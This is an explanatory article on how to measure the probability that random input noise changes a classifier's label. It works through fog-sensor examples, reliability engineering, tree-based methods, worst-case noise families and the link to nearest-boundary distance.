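# Misclassification risk under input noise: measuring the probability mass beyond a classifier's decision boundary

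## Classifiers, noisy inputs and the decision boundary

Misclassification risk under input noise is the probability that random error in the input changes the label a classifier returns. A classifier is a function that takes an input, usually a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "fog" or "no fog". The numbers are seldom exact, because sensors fluctuate, people mistype, and software sometimes garbles values passed between systems. The recorded input is called the nominal input. The noise distribution gives the probabilities of the other inputs that could have occurred in its place, and the classifier may label some of them differently.

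A noisy input counts as "misclassified" here if its label differs from the reference label, the one that the classifier gives to the nominal input. The risk therefore concerns whether a prediction is stable, not whether it is correct. A classifier that returns "no fog" for every input is immune to noise but wrong whenever there is fog. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, examine single predictions and deliberately ignore whether the original label was right. In their example, an insurer's model rejects an applicant. If the applicant challenges the decision, the insurer would like to show that slightly different figures would have led to the same result.

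### Regions, scores and the margin function

If a classifier's input is a single number, each possible input is a point on a line. Two numbers give a point on a plane, and a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels gives a point in a space of 784 dimensions, which still has distances and directions. The classifier assigns a label to every point, which divides the space into regions. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) describe a network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from a second aircraft. Its inputs are the positions, orientations and velocities of both aircraft, and its output is one of five steering decisions, such as "hard left" or "soft left". Its input space therefore has five regions, one for each decision, and each region may consist of several separate pieces. The decision boundary is the set of points at which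 the label changes.

Most classifiers arrive at a label by way of scores. The network computes one number for each label, and the label with the highest number wins. Write z₁(x), z₂(x) and so on for the scores at an input x, and c for the reference label. Webb and colleagues then define the function

s(x) = max over i ≠ c of [ zᵢ(x) − z_c(x) ],

which is the highest rival score minus the score of the reference label. Their name for it is "property function", because the same construction can express requirements other than an unchanged label. For classification, "margin function" describes it better.

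Suppose a weather classifier has the labels "clear", "mist" and "fog", and its scores at the nominal input are 0.2, 3.4 and 2.1. The reference label c is "mist", the strongest rival is "fog", and the margin function is 2.1 − 3.4 = −1.3. Noise then shifts the input, and the scores become 0.5, 2.8 and 3.0. The predicted label changes to "fog", and the margin function becomes 3.0 − 2.8 = +0.2. The reference label is still "mist" in the second calculation. If it changed with the predicted label, the margin function could never be positive.

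The misclassified region is the set of all inputs where s(x) ≥ 0, and the decision boundary around the nominal input's region is where s(x) = 0. Other authors reverse the sign, as in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020), where a negative value marks a misclassified input. The choice doesn't affect any result, but readers comparing papers need to check which sign each one uses.

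A margin of −1.3 is a difference between two scores, not a distance from the boundary. Scores have no fixed scale, so doubling every score doubles the margin at every point without moving the boundary. An input's distance from the boundary, in degrees, metres or pixel brightness, depends on how quickly the scores change as the input changes.

### A fog warning from a single reading

Scher and Trügler trained a neural network on ten weather variables to predict whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria would be below or above 10 kilometres. A much simpler fog classifier is enough to show how noise turns into a probability of misclassification. In this example, a sensor measures how much light the air scatters back, and a program warns of fog whenever the reading is 50 units or more. The sensor now reads 40, so the program gives no warning.

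With one input and one threshold, the margin function is s(x) = x − 50. It equals −10 at the nominal input and zero at the threshold, so the boundary is the single point 50 and the misclassified region is x ≥ 50. Calculating the probability that noise moves the reading into that region requires a description of the noise.

The usual model for input noise is the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that often describes a sum of many small independent errors well. Its mean, which gives its centre, and its standard deviation σ, which gives its spread, determine it fully. About 68% of draws fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. If the sensor's error has mean zero and a standard deviation of 5 units, the threshold, which is 10 units above the reading, is two standard deviations away.

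The cumulative function Φ converts that count into a probability. Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable, one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, comes out at or below z:

Φ(z) = ∫ from −∞ to z of (1/√(2π)) · exp(−t²/2) dt.

The integral has no elementary formula, but every statistics package computes it. The noise changes the label if the error is at least +10, which means the error divided by σ is at least 2. Since the bell curve is symmetric, the chance that sensor noise changes the program's answer is 1 − Φ(2) = Φ(−2) = 0.0228, or about 2.3%.

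Lower readings are safer, and the gain is far from proportional:

| Reading | Distance to the threshold | In standard deviations | Chance that noise changes the label | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 units | 2 | Φ(−2) = 0.0228 | 1 in 44 |
| 35 | 15 units | 3 | Φ(−3) = 0.00135 | 1 in 740 |
| 30 | 20 units | 4 | Φ(−4) = 0.0000317 | 1 in 32,000 |

The distance doubles from the first row to the last, while the probability falls by a factor of about 700. It falls this steeply because the exponent of the bell curve contains the square of the distance.

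A 2.3% chance of a false warning per reading matters more when the program runs often. If the sensor took 24 readings in a day, each with a nominal value of 40 and an independent error, the chance of at least one false warning would be 1 − (1 − 0.0228)²⁴, or about 42%.

The figures in the table also depend on the assumption of normal noise, especially at larger distances. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. With the same standard deviation, it gives 3.0% at two standard deviations, close to the normal value, but 0.17% at four, about 55 times the normal value. Scher and Trügler accept the normal distribution as the easiest choice for continuous inputs where it suits the application, but they insist that describing the uncertainty takes expert knowledge of the case at hand. For example, a temperature sensor's noise may differ between hot and cold conditions,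 and a percentage cannot fall below zero.

### Chance noise and deliberate changes

For the fog rule, the misclassification probability P is 2.3%, which is the chance that random noise changes the label. The nearest-boundary distance d is 10 units, which is the smallest change that someone could deliberately make to the input to change the label.

Most research on the robustness of neural networks has pursued the second question. It grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the network returns a wrong label. Scher and Trügler point out that these alterations exploit specific features of the model or its training data, so they are not random, though they tend to look like random noise. A classifier has adversarial robustness within a stated distance if no change of that size or smaller alters the label. For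 example, the fog rule at a reading of 40 is robust to changes of up to 8 units because no change of that size can reach the threshold.

Yet sensor noise changes the same rule's output at the same reading once in 44 times, since normal noise can exceed 8 units. With a better sensor, whose noise has a standard deviation of 2.5 units, the nearest-boundary distance is still 10 units, but the threshold is now four standard deviations away and P drops to about 1 in 32,000. The distance depends only on the classifier, the nominal input and how one measures length, whereas the probability also depends on the noise.

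Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, report that the German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2:2020 distinguishes adversarial robustness, which assumes an active opponent, from corruption robustness, which covers natural causes such as ageing hardware or a shift in the data. The specification treats adversarial robustness as a security matter and corruption robustness as a safety matter. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, depart from adversarial measures on the grounds that in many settings the disturbance arises by chance.

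The dispute over which question matters more is partly about what users can reasonably demand. Webb and colleagues argue that for many applications, and perhaps most, a proof that no label-changing input exists is neither necessary nor achievable. Their example is a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train such a network to perfection, so a yes-or-no test would only confirm that failures exist. To decide whether the car may go on the road, the manufacturer needs to know how often failures occur and whether that rate is acceptably low.

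The argument for measuring the probability of misclassification is convincing when the noise occurs naturally. It is weak when an attacker chooses the inputs, because a search algorithm might find an input that changes the label even if only one in a billion does. A system that faces both sensor noise and hostile users needs to be assessed on how likely random noise is to change the label and on whether an attacker can find an input that does.

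### Origins in structural engineering

Civil engineers were calculating probabilities of this kind long before anyone applied them to neural networks. In structural reliability, they calculate the probability that the load on a structure exceeds its strength. Older practice relied on fixed allowable stresses. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the new field grew around the idea that engineers could model many of the uncertainties in loads and strengths probabilistically. Freudenthal (1961) was already examining reliability and the risk of failure as a basis for safety analysis.

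The simplest case has the same arithmetic as the fog rule. Duke University's *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026), a set of course notes, treats the demand D on a structure and its capacity C as random. The structure fails when the gap G = D − C is above zero. Suppose the load on a beam averages 300 kilonewtons with a standard deviation of 30, the beam's strength averages 400 with a standard deviation of 40, and the two are independent and normal. The gap is then also normal, with a mean of −100 and a standard deviation of √(30² + 40²) = 50. The failure threshold of zero is two standard deviations above the mean, so the probability of failure is Φ(−2), the same 2.3%.

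Engineers often quote the number of standard deviations instead of the probability. *Annex C* of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) model code defines this number, the reliability index, as β = −Φ⁻¹(P_f), where P_f is the failure probability and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. An index of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.0228, and an index of 4 to 0.0000317. The definition applies whether or not the gap is normal, so β can be a more readable scale for very small probabilities.

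The margin function has the same form as the capacity gap, with the reference label's score in place of the strength and the highest rival score in place of the load. The label changes when the rival score exceeds the reference label's score. The beam example assumes that the load and the strength are both normally distributed. This assumption does not carry over to a neural network's scores, which are complicated functions of the input and can have a distribution with no simple formula even when the input noise is normal.

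The engineering approach reached neural networks gradually. Webb and colleagues (preprint November 2018, usually cited as 2019) defined robustness as the probability of a violation, obtained by integrating the noise distribution over the misclassified region. They computed it with a technique from rare-event statistics. In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) explicitly described their simulation as inspired by statistical reliability engineering. They also borrowed one of that field's standard techniques, rewriting every uncertain quantity as a function of standard normal variables so that a single procedure can handle many kinds of noise.

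Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, later compared their own estimator with classical engineering methods on networks that classify small images. One of those methods was the first-order reliability method, which estimates the failure probability from the nearest failure point alone. Engineers still use it, as in the slope-stability study *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026). In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) benchmarked 229 trained models, measuring both whether a worst-case input change makes the prediction wrong and the probability that a random change leaves it correct.

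## The probability that noise changes the label

In the fog rule, the misclassified region is everything from 50 upwards, and one value of Φ gives its probability. With two or more inputs, the region can have almost any shape. The general definition therefore adds up the noise distribution over the whole region. Webb and colleagues write this as an integral:

P = ∫ 1{s(x) ≥ 0} · p(x) dx.

The function p(x) is the density of the noise distribution, meaning the probability per unit of volume near x. The indicator 1{s(x) ≥ 0} equals 1 where the margin function is zero or positive and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the density by the indicator removes everything outside the misclassified region, so the integral is the total probability of that region. If the inputs are discrete, as pixel values are, a sum replaces the integral.

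The calculation is easiest to follow for a decision tree, a classifier that compares one input at a time with a threshold. Suppose the fog program also measures humidity and warns only if the light reading is at least 50 and humidity is at least 90%. The two thresholds divide the plane of possible readings into four rectangles, and the program returns "fog" in only one of them. The sensors read 40 and 88, with independent normal errors whose standard deviations are 5 and 2. The chance of landing in the "fog" rectangle is Φ(−2) · Φ(−1) = 0.0228 · 0.1587, or about 0.36%.

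Schweimer and Scher (2022), in *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions*, apply the same idea to trained trees. They extract every threshold, cut the input space into boxes, and integrate the density over each box that has the original label. These integrals sum to 1 − P. The number of boxes is the product, over all inputs, of the number of thresholds plus one, so ten inputs with nine thresholds each produce ten billion boxes. To save time, they suggest keeping only the boxes near the ellipsoid that contains 99% of the noise. This changes the result by at most one percentage point, which is acceptable if P is around 20% but far too coarse for a tolerance of one in 10,000.

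Averaging the trees' separate probabilities can give the wrong probability for a random forest, because the forest classifies by majority vote. For example, if three trees agree on the nominal input and each changes its label with probability 10%, the average is 10%. The majority also changes with probability 10% if the trees all change in the same part of the input space, but it never changes if they change in three separate parts, because two trees always outvote the third. Schweimer and Scher therefore merge the thresholds of all the trees and classify each box with the whole forest.

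### A noise distribution for each prediction

The density in the definition of Webb and colleagues need not be centred on any recorded input. For the aircraft network, it could cover a whole range of encounters, and P would then be the probability that the network violates a safety requirement in an encounter drawn from that range. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Robustness of Machine Learning Models Beyond Adversarial Attacks*, an earlier version of the preprint that later gained the fog experiment, tie the distribution to a single prediction. If f(x) is the label at the nominal input and e is the error, their measure amounts to

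P(x) = ∫ 1{f(x + e) ≠ f(x)} · pₓ(e) de.

The subscript in pₓ means that each input can have its own noise. A reading of 40 with a standard deviation of 5 and a reading of 30 with a standard deviation of 10 are both two standard deviations from the threshold, so both have a P of 2.3%. The definition also covers models that predict a quantity instead of a label, for which the user sets a threshold γ and the output counts as changed if it moves by more than γ.

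Neither version of the preprint prints the formula in this form. The earlier one integrates the indicator alone, without the density, which gives the volume of the misclassified region. The revised one includes the density but divides the result by that volume:

∫ 1{f(x + e) ≠ f(x)} · pₓ(e) de / ∫ 1{f(x + e) ≠ f(x)} de.

This ratio is the average density in the misclassified region, not a probability. For the fog rule, the region has infinite length, so the ratio is zero. If the sensor's scale ended at 100, the region would be 50 units long and the ratio would be 0.0228 / 50 = 0.00046 per unit. Recording the same readings in tenths of a unit would make the ratio ten times smaller without changing the risk of a false warning.

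A probability density integrates to one over all possible inputs, so its integral over any region is already a probability and needs no divisor. If the weights don't add up to one, the result must be divided by their total over all possible inputs, not just the misclassified ones.

The error appears to affect only the printed equation. In the appendix to the revised version, Scher and Trügler integrate the density without a divisor. In their experiments, they count the fraction of random draws that change the label, which converges to the correct P. Schweimer and Scher repeat the formula without the density in their introduction but use the correct one for their boxes. There seems to be no journal version to check the equation against. In September 2025, the author page *Sebastian Scher* in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, listed only the preprint.

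### The original prediction or the true label

Scher and Trügler compare each noisy prediction with the original one. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *𝜀-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, compare the noisy prediction with the true label of the test input. The results are the same whenever the original prediction is correct, but can differ when it is wrong.

Suppose there is fog at the airport even though the sensor reads 40, so the program's original answer, "no fog", is wrong. If P is the probability that noise changes that answer, P is 2.3% and the prediction is stable. If P is instead the probability that the answer under noise is wrong, P is 97.7%, because only the rare readings of 50 or more produce the right warning. For a wrong answer that no noise could change, P would be 0 under the first definition and 1 under the second.

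The original prediction is the natural reference for the insurer's rejected applicant, who disputes that particular decision. The true label is more useful to a car manufacturer, which cares about wrong answers. However, the true label is available only for test data, so once the system is running, its operator can usually calculate only how stable its predictions are.

A classifier's error rate on exact inputs, E, and the average probability that noise changes its label, P̄, together bound its error rate under noise. A noisy prediction can be wrong only if the original prediction was wrong or the label changed, so the error rate under noise is at most E + P̄. It is also at least the difference between E and P̄. For example, a classifier with an 8% error rate on exact inputs and a 3% average chance of a label change will be wrong on between 5% and 11% of noisy inputs.

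Sometimes several labels are acceptable. Huang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that mistakes another car for a truck but still avoids it. They therefore allow a set of acceptable labels. The margin function then becomes the highest score outside the set minus the highest score inside it. In the earlier weather example, noise changed the label from "mist" to "fog". If a driver needs the same warning for both, the margin is the score for "clear" minus the score for "fog", or 0.5 − 3.0 = −2.5. This is negative, so the noisy input doesn't count as an error.

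### Averages and tolerances

An average over many inputs can hide a few very unstable ones. Consider two classifiers, each tested on 100 inputs. For one, P is 0 on 99 inputs and 0.5 on the last. For the other, P is 0.005 on every input. The mean is 0.005 in both cases, but the share of inputs that meet a given tolerance is very different:

| Classifier | Mean P | Inputs with P of at most 1% | Inputs with P of at most 0.1% |
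|---|---|---|---|
| 99 inputs at 0, one at 0.5 | 0.005 | 99 | 99 |
| 100 inputs at 0.005 | 0.005 | 100 | 0 |

Over a long period, noise will change about the same number of labels for both classifiers. The mean is enough for an operator who only needs that total, but it is of little use to the one applicant whose decision has about a 50% chance of changing.

Many safety requirements set a tolerance that a system either meets or fails. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) proposed the term "probabilistic robustness" for the requirement that a network be robust with probability at least 1 − ε under a given distribution of inputs. The abstract presents this as a compromise between definitions too weak to be useful and those too strong for practical networks to satisfy.

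Such definitions don't always require the label to stay the same. Schweimer and Scher describe one that considers randomly drawn pairs of inputs that are close together. The network is robust if, with high enough probability, the distance between the outputs is less than a fixed multiple k of the distance between the inputs. This limits how quickly the scores change, which is related to label stability but not the same. A tiny change can reverse the order of two nearly tied scores while easily satisfying the limit, and scores can change rapidly without affecting the label if one is far ahead.

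Huang and colleagues keep the label as the criterion. They call a network ε-weakened robust at an input if correctly labelled points make up more than a share 1 − ε of the ball of radius r around it:

volume of correctly labelled points in the ball / volume of the ball > 1 − ε.

The divisor is correct here because it covers every allowed input. The condition is the same as P < ε when the noise is uniform over the ball and the true label is the reference. They argue for a tolerance because perfectly safe regions are usually too small to be informative. They cite a result for a well-trained image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where more than 90% of the regions around test images were unsafe at a radius of 2/255 of the brightness scale, so a yes-or-no test would fail nearly all of these images.

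They also look for the largest radius at which a network still meets the tolerance. That radius can mislead, because a network can fail at one radius and pass at a larger one. For example, a classifier might have a single input with a nominal value of 0 and err only between 1 and 1.2. At a radius of 1.2, errors fill 0.2 of 2.4 units, or 8.3%. At a radius of 4, they fill 0.2 of 8 units, or 2.5%. With a tolerance of 5%, the classifier fails at the smaller radius and passes at the larger one. This can't happen with adversarial robustness, where an error within some distance is also within every greater distance.

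Deciding exactly whether a network meets a tolerance is very hard in general. Huang and colleagues prove that the problem is PP-complete, which means it is among the hardest in a class of majority problems, such as deciding whether at least half of all true-or-false assignments satisfy a logical formula. They prove this by turning such a formula into a neural network, so a fast method for checking the network would also solve the formula problem. Nobody knows a fast exact method for either, so the researchers use random samples and limit the probability of wrongly declaring a network robust.

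### Choosing the noise distribution

The simplest choice is a uniform distribution over a ball, with the same density everywhere within a radius r and none beyond it. Webb and colleagues suggest it for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. It requires only one number, r, and covers the same region that adversarial tests search. But for inputs with many dimensions, nearly all draws have an error close to r, so the distribution barely represents smaller errors. In n dimensions, the share of a ball's volume within 99% of its radius is 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.04% for an image of 784 pixels.

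A normal distribution suits many physical measurements better. With several inputs, it needs a covariance matrix Σ, a table that contains the variance of each input's error on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of errors elsewhere. The density for N inputs with nominal value μ is

p(x) = exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)) / √((2π)ᴺ |Σ|),

where |Σ| is the determinant of the matrix. The covariances matter when one cause affects several sensors, as when sunlight warms two thermometers at once. Correlation can raise or lower P, depending on whether it directs the errors towards the boundary or along it.

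Errors may also be correlated without being normal. Schweimer and Scher handle many such cases by converting each input to a normal scale. If 95% of an input's possible values lie below a threshold, they move the threshold to 1.645, the point with 95% of a standard normal distribution below it. They then convert the rank correlation ρ between two inputs, which measures how consistently one rises with the other, into an ordinary correlation of 2 · sin(πρ/6). A rank correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.518. The method suits trees because it stretches each axis separately, so every box remains a box. A neural network's boundary would change shape, so it is simpler to draw normal values and convert them back to the original scale before the network classifies them.

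For categorical inputs, such as occupation or postcode, Scher and Trügler propose a transition matrix that gives the probability of each value changing to each other value. Suppose an applicant's recorded occupation is A, with a 2% chance that it should be B and a 1% chance that it should be C. Errors in the applicant's other details change the decision with probability 2.3% if the occupation is A and 5% if it is B. If it is C, the decision always changes. The total probability of a changed decision is 0.97 · 0.023 + 0.02 · 0.05 + 0.01 · 1, or about 3.3%, and almost a third of that comes from C.

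Scher and Trügler describe the matrix as symmetric, which can mislead when some categories are much more common than others. Suppose clerks enter the wrong smoking status for 1% of applicants, and 99% of applicants don't smoke. Out of 10,000 applicants, 100 smoke, and the clerks record 99 of them correctly. They also record 99 of the 9,900 non-smokers as smokers. Half of the "smoker" records are therefore wrong, even though only 1% of all entries are. An insurer who wants to know whether the true figures would have led to the same decision needs the 50% error rate.

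For sensors, P also depends on whether it refers to the true value or to a repeat measurement. Suppose a sensor with a standard deviation of 5 reads 40, and nothing else is known about the true value. The true value has a normal distribution around 40 with a standard deviation of 5, so the chance that it is 50 or more is 2.3%. A second reading would add its own error, which raises the standard deviation to √50, or about 7.1. The chance that the second reading is 50 or more is therefore 7.9%, over three times as high.

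An ensemble, a set of equally plausible versions of the same measurements, avoids some of this guesswork. For their fog classifier, Scher and Trügler used a reconstruction of past weather that provides a best estimate and ten alternatives for every hour. Since each alternative contains all the weather variables, they could estimate a separate covariance matrix for each hour. But a covariance matrix computed from ten alternatives around their mean has at most nine independent directions. At least one combination of the ten variables therefore appears to have no error, and the calculation would miss any label change caused by error in that combination.

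The noise distribution can reflect more than how often each input occurs. Webb and colleagues note that users could give more weight to inputs where a violation would do more damage. This may be sensible for comparing networks, but the result is then a weighted score, so a value of 1% no longer means one error in a hundred inputs.

### When the assumed noise is wrong

Small mistakes in the noise distribution matter most when P is small. The fog rule at readings of 40 and 30 illustrates this:

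| Actual error of the sensor | P at a reading of 40 | P at a reading of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 5, as assumed | 2.3% | 0.0032% |
| Normal, standard deviation 6 | 4.8% | 0.043% |
| Normal, standard deviation 5, but 2 units too high on average | 5.5% | 0.016% |

Underestimating the standard deviation by one unit halves the calculated risk at 40. With the same error at 30, the true risk is about 13 times the calculated risk. An engineer can often estimate a sensor's standard deviation to within 20%, which is accurate enough to distinguish a 2% risk from a 20% risk, but not to support a claim that the risk is one in 30,000.

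Using the wrong noise distribution changes P by at most the total variation distance between that distribution and the true one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of inputs. If this distance is at most 0.01, the estimate of P is off by at most one percentage point. That bound is useful when P is 20% but almost worthless when P is 0.01%, because the error could be 100 times P.

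Scher and Trügler tested how much the assumed correlations matter on two small public datasets. They calculated robustness once with independent errors of equal size and once with a randomly generated covariance matrix that had the same total variance. The robustness of a small random forest differed noticeably between the two assumptions on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, but a neural network's results hardly changed on Ionosphere, a dataset of radar signals.

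The Ionosphere result is weaker evidence than it looks because its random matrices were much closer to describing equal, independent errors than those for Iris. Iris has four inputs, and the researchers used 32 from Ionosphere. With their method of generating matrices, the noise variance in any fixed direction typically differs from its average by about 58% with four inputs but only about 25% with 32. Real sensor errors with one dominant common cause could be much further from equal and independent.

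### The worst case over several distributions

If nobody knows the noise distribution exactly, one option is to name a family of plausible distributions and report the highest P among them:

P* = max over q in the family of P_q(s(X) ≥ 0).

If P* is within the tolerance, the classifier passes whichever member of the family is correct. For the fog rule, an engineer might be confident that the noise is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation between 4 and 6. At a reading of 40, the worst member has a standard deviation of 6, which gives a P* of 4.8%.

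Allowing a larger family of noise distributions gives a much higher worst-case probability. Suppose the engineer knows only that the mean error is zero and the standard deviation is 5. Cantelli's inequality then gives a worst-case probability of 1 / (1 + k²) that the error reaches a threshold k standard deviations above the mean. For k = 2, that is 20%, almost nine times the normal value, and for k = 4 it is 5.9%, compared with 0.0032%. The distribution that reaches 20% produces an error of −2.5 four times out of five and +10 once out of five. Most engineers would rule out this distribution because no ordinary sensor behaves like this, but the bound still allows for it.

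At the extreme, the family could include every distribution confined to a given distance from the nominal input. If any point within that distance is misclassified, one of these distributions puts all its probability on that point, so P* is 1. Otherwise, P* is 0. This is the test for adversarial robustness, which is therefore the special case of the probabilistic measure in which only the noise's maximum size is known.

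P* can be difficult to compute because the indicator jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary. A common substitute is conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance. At a level ε, it is the average of the margin function over the worst share ε of cases:

CVaR_ε = min over t of [ t + E[max(s(X) − t, 0)] / ε ].

If the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average margin over the worst share ε of cases, is below zero, then at most a share ε of cases can be misclassified. The worst-case conditional value-at-risk is the largest value over a family of distributions. If it is negative, the misclassification probability P is at most ε for every distribution in the family. Unlike P, conditional value-at-risk takes into account how far the margin exceeds zero. However, its size depends on the arbitrary scale of the scores, so only its sign can be compared between networks.

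The substitute is stricter than the tolerance it replaces. For the fog rule at a reading of 40 with normal noise, P is 2.3%, which is within a tolerance of 5%. But the average margin in the worst 5% of cases is −10 + 2.063 · 5 = +0.3, which is above zero, so the rule fails the substitute. At a reading of 39, the rule passes both tests.

The two tests set the same limit when the boundary is flat and the family contains every distribution with the given mean and standard deviation. For a tolerance of 5%, the nominal input must then be at least √(0.95/0.05) = 4.36 standard deviations from the boundary. The fog program could meet the tolerance only for readings up to about 28, compared with about 42 if the noise were known to be normal. A few hundred calibration measurements would rule out the strangest distributions, which could help more than improving the classifier.

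### Errors that exist but have probability zero

A P of exactly zero is nearly equivalent to formal verification in the traditional sense, a proof that the network has no errors. Webb and colleagues treat the two as the same, but a set of errors can exist and still have zero probability. Suppose a margin function rises to zero at a reading of 50 and is negative everywhere else. That reading counts as misclassified, and a formal verifier would report it, but the probability of drawing exactly 50 is zero under any continuous noise distribution.

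Huang and colleagues prove a lemma that rules out most cases of this kind. If a network is continuous and one label has strictly the highest score at some point, that label also has the highest score throughout a small neighbourhood of the point. Any error that is not an exact tie is therefore surrounded by a region of errors. This region has positive volume, so P is above zero as long as the noise density is positive there. Nearly all standard networks are continuous, with exceptions such as those that use step functions.

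The condition on the density fails for some noise distributions. Noise drawn uniformly from a ball has zero probability of reaching an error outside the ball, even one just beyond its surface. If the noise has zero variance in some direction, as when its covariance matrix is estimated from ten weather ensemble members, it stays within a flat slice of the input space and has zero probability of reaching errors outside that slice.

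Normal noise with a full covariance matrix causes the opposite problem. Its density is positive everywhere, so P is above zero for any continuous network that gives another label a strictly higher score at some input, however far that input is from the nominal one. In the fog rule example, a reading of 0 is ten standard deviations from the threshold, and P is about 8 in 10²⁴. No practical decision depends on whether such a number is exactly zero, so for random noise it is more useful to require that P stay below a tolerance.

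### Noise that changes the correct answer

The definition treats every label change as an error. This is appropriate if the noise affects only the measurement, because a sensor's misreading doesn't change whether there is fog. But some distributions describe changes in the world itself, such as the variation in weather over the next hour. If the air scatters more light because fog has formed, a program that switches to "fog" is correct, and the switch shouldn't count as a misclassification. For such changes, the prediction has to be compared with the correct label of each altered input, which takes a lot of work because someone has to determine those labels.

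Another option is to keep the noise too small to change the class. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* sets the noise size from the smallest distance between examples of different classes in the dataset. If the closest pair is 6 units apart, noise of less than 3 units can't turn both into the same input. A classifier could therefore label all the noisy examples correctly, so the metric treats any loss of accuracy as avoidable. Classifiers can be compared this way on one dataset, but the chosen noise may be much smaller than the noise they encounter in use. Adding examples to the dataset can also reduce the minimum distance but never increase it, and a single mislabelled example near another class could reduce it to almost nothing.

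When real noise is large enough to make the classes overlap, some errors are unavoidable. Suppose the air scatters exactly 45 units on every clear day and 55 on every foggy day, and both are equally common. A threshold of 50 would separate exact readings perfectly. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 5 spreads the readings into two overlapping bell curves, and the threshold gives the wrong answer with probability Φ(−1), or 15.9%, on both kinds of day. No rule has a lower average error, because this one always picks the more probable class.

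This lowest possible error rate is the Bayes error. For two classes with frequencies π₁ and π₂ and noisy-input densities p₁ and p₂, it is

B = ∫ min(π₁p₁(x), π₂p₂(x)) dx.

The Bayes error limits probabilistic robust accuracy, the share A of inputs for which noise produces a label other than the true one with probability at most κ. The inputs that pass contribute an error of at most κ each, and the rest contribute at most 1. The average error is therefore at most κA + (1 − A), and it can't be lower than B. Rearranging gives

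A ≤ (1 − B) / (1 − κ).

With B = 15.9% and a tolerance of 5%, no classifier can be robust on more than 88.6% of inputs. The maximum in this example is 50%, because no rule can bring the error down to 5% on both clear and foggy days when the average must be at least 15.9%. Raising the threshold to 53.2 lowers the error on clear days to 5% but raises it on foggy days to 36%. With a tolerance of 20%, the original threshold of 50 keeps the error within tolerance on every day.

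The limit applies only when the true label is the reference. A program that never warns of fog always agrees with its own predictions, so its error is zero when those are the reference. If a classifier fails a tolerance measured against true labels, its developers should estimate the Bayes error before retraining it, because a more accurate sensor may be the only remedy.

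## Distance to the nearest boundary point, and what it leaves out

The misclassification probability requires a noise distribution and an integral over a region of any shape. The nearest-boundary distance d requires neither, so many robustness scores rely on it. For the fog rule at a reading of 40, it is simply 10 units. With several inputs, finding it is a minimisation problem:

d = min over r of ‖r‖, subject to s(x + r) ≥ 0.

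Here r is a change to the nominal input x, and ‖r‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared components. The distance d is the length of the shortest change that alters the label. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this definition for classifiers with two labels and averages d over all inputs to describe a whole classifier.

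The distance to the nearest boundary point depends on how one measures length. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) show this on photographs in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*. The smallest alteration that changes the label tends to spread over the whole image if length means the largest change to any one pixel value, and to fall on a few pixels if it means the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The ordinary length defined above is the natural choice for isotropic Gaussian noise, whose density depends only on that length.

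The same minimisation also produces explanations of automated decisions. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to a person's data that would have led to a different decision. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) imagines a bank's program that refuses an applicant a loan but would have approved it if she earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer outstanding loan. She could also deceive the program by claiming two more pets than she has, which would be an adversarial example. Freiesleben requires an adversarial example to receive a wrong label, not just a different one, but allows it to be somewhat further from the original than a counterfactual, which must be as close as possible.

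Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for finding counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. The distinction between the two doesn't affect d, which is the length of the shortest label-changing alteration, whatever its purpose. Most search methods only approximate this minimum. Any label-changing input they find is at least d away, so an imperfect search makes the prediction look more robust than it is.

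### When distance determines the probability

The distance fixes P exactly if the boundary is flat and the noise is isotropic Gaussian. A flat boundary arises from a linear margin function,

s(x) = w · x + b,

where w contains one weight for each input and w · x is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. The misclassified region is then a half-space, and w points towards it at a right angle to the boundary.

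A change r adds w · r to the margin. Among all changes of a given length, this sum is largest when r points in the same direction as w, where it equals ‖w‖ · ‖r‖. The label changes when the addition reaches −s(x), so

d = −s(x) / ‖w‖.

Dividing by ‖w‖ removes the arbitrary scale of the scores.

Now replace the chosen change r with a random error e. If each input has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, then w · e is a sum of independent normal variables. It is therefore normal too, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖. The label changes when w · e is at least −s(x), which equals d‖w‖. That threshold is d/σ standard deviations above the mean, so

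P = Φ(−d/σ).

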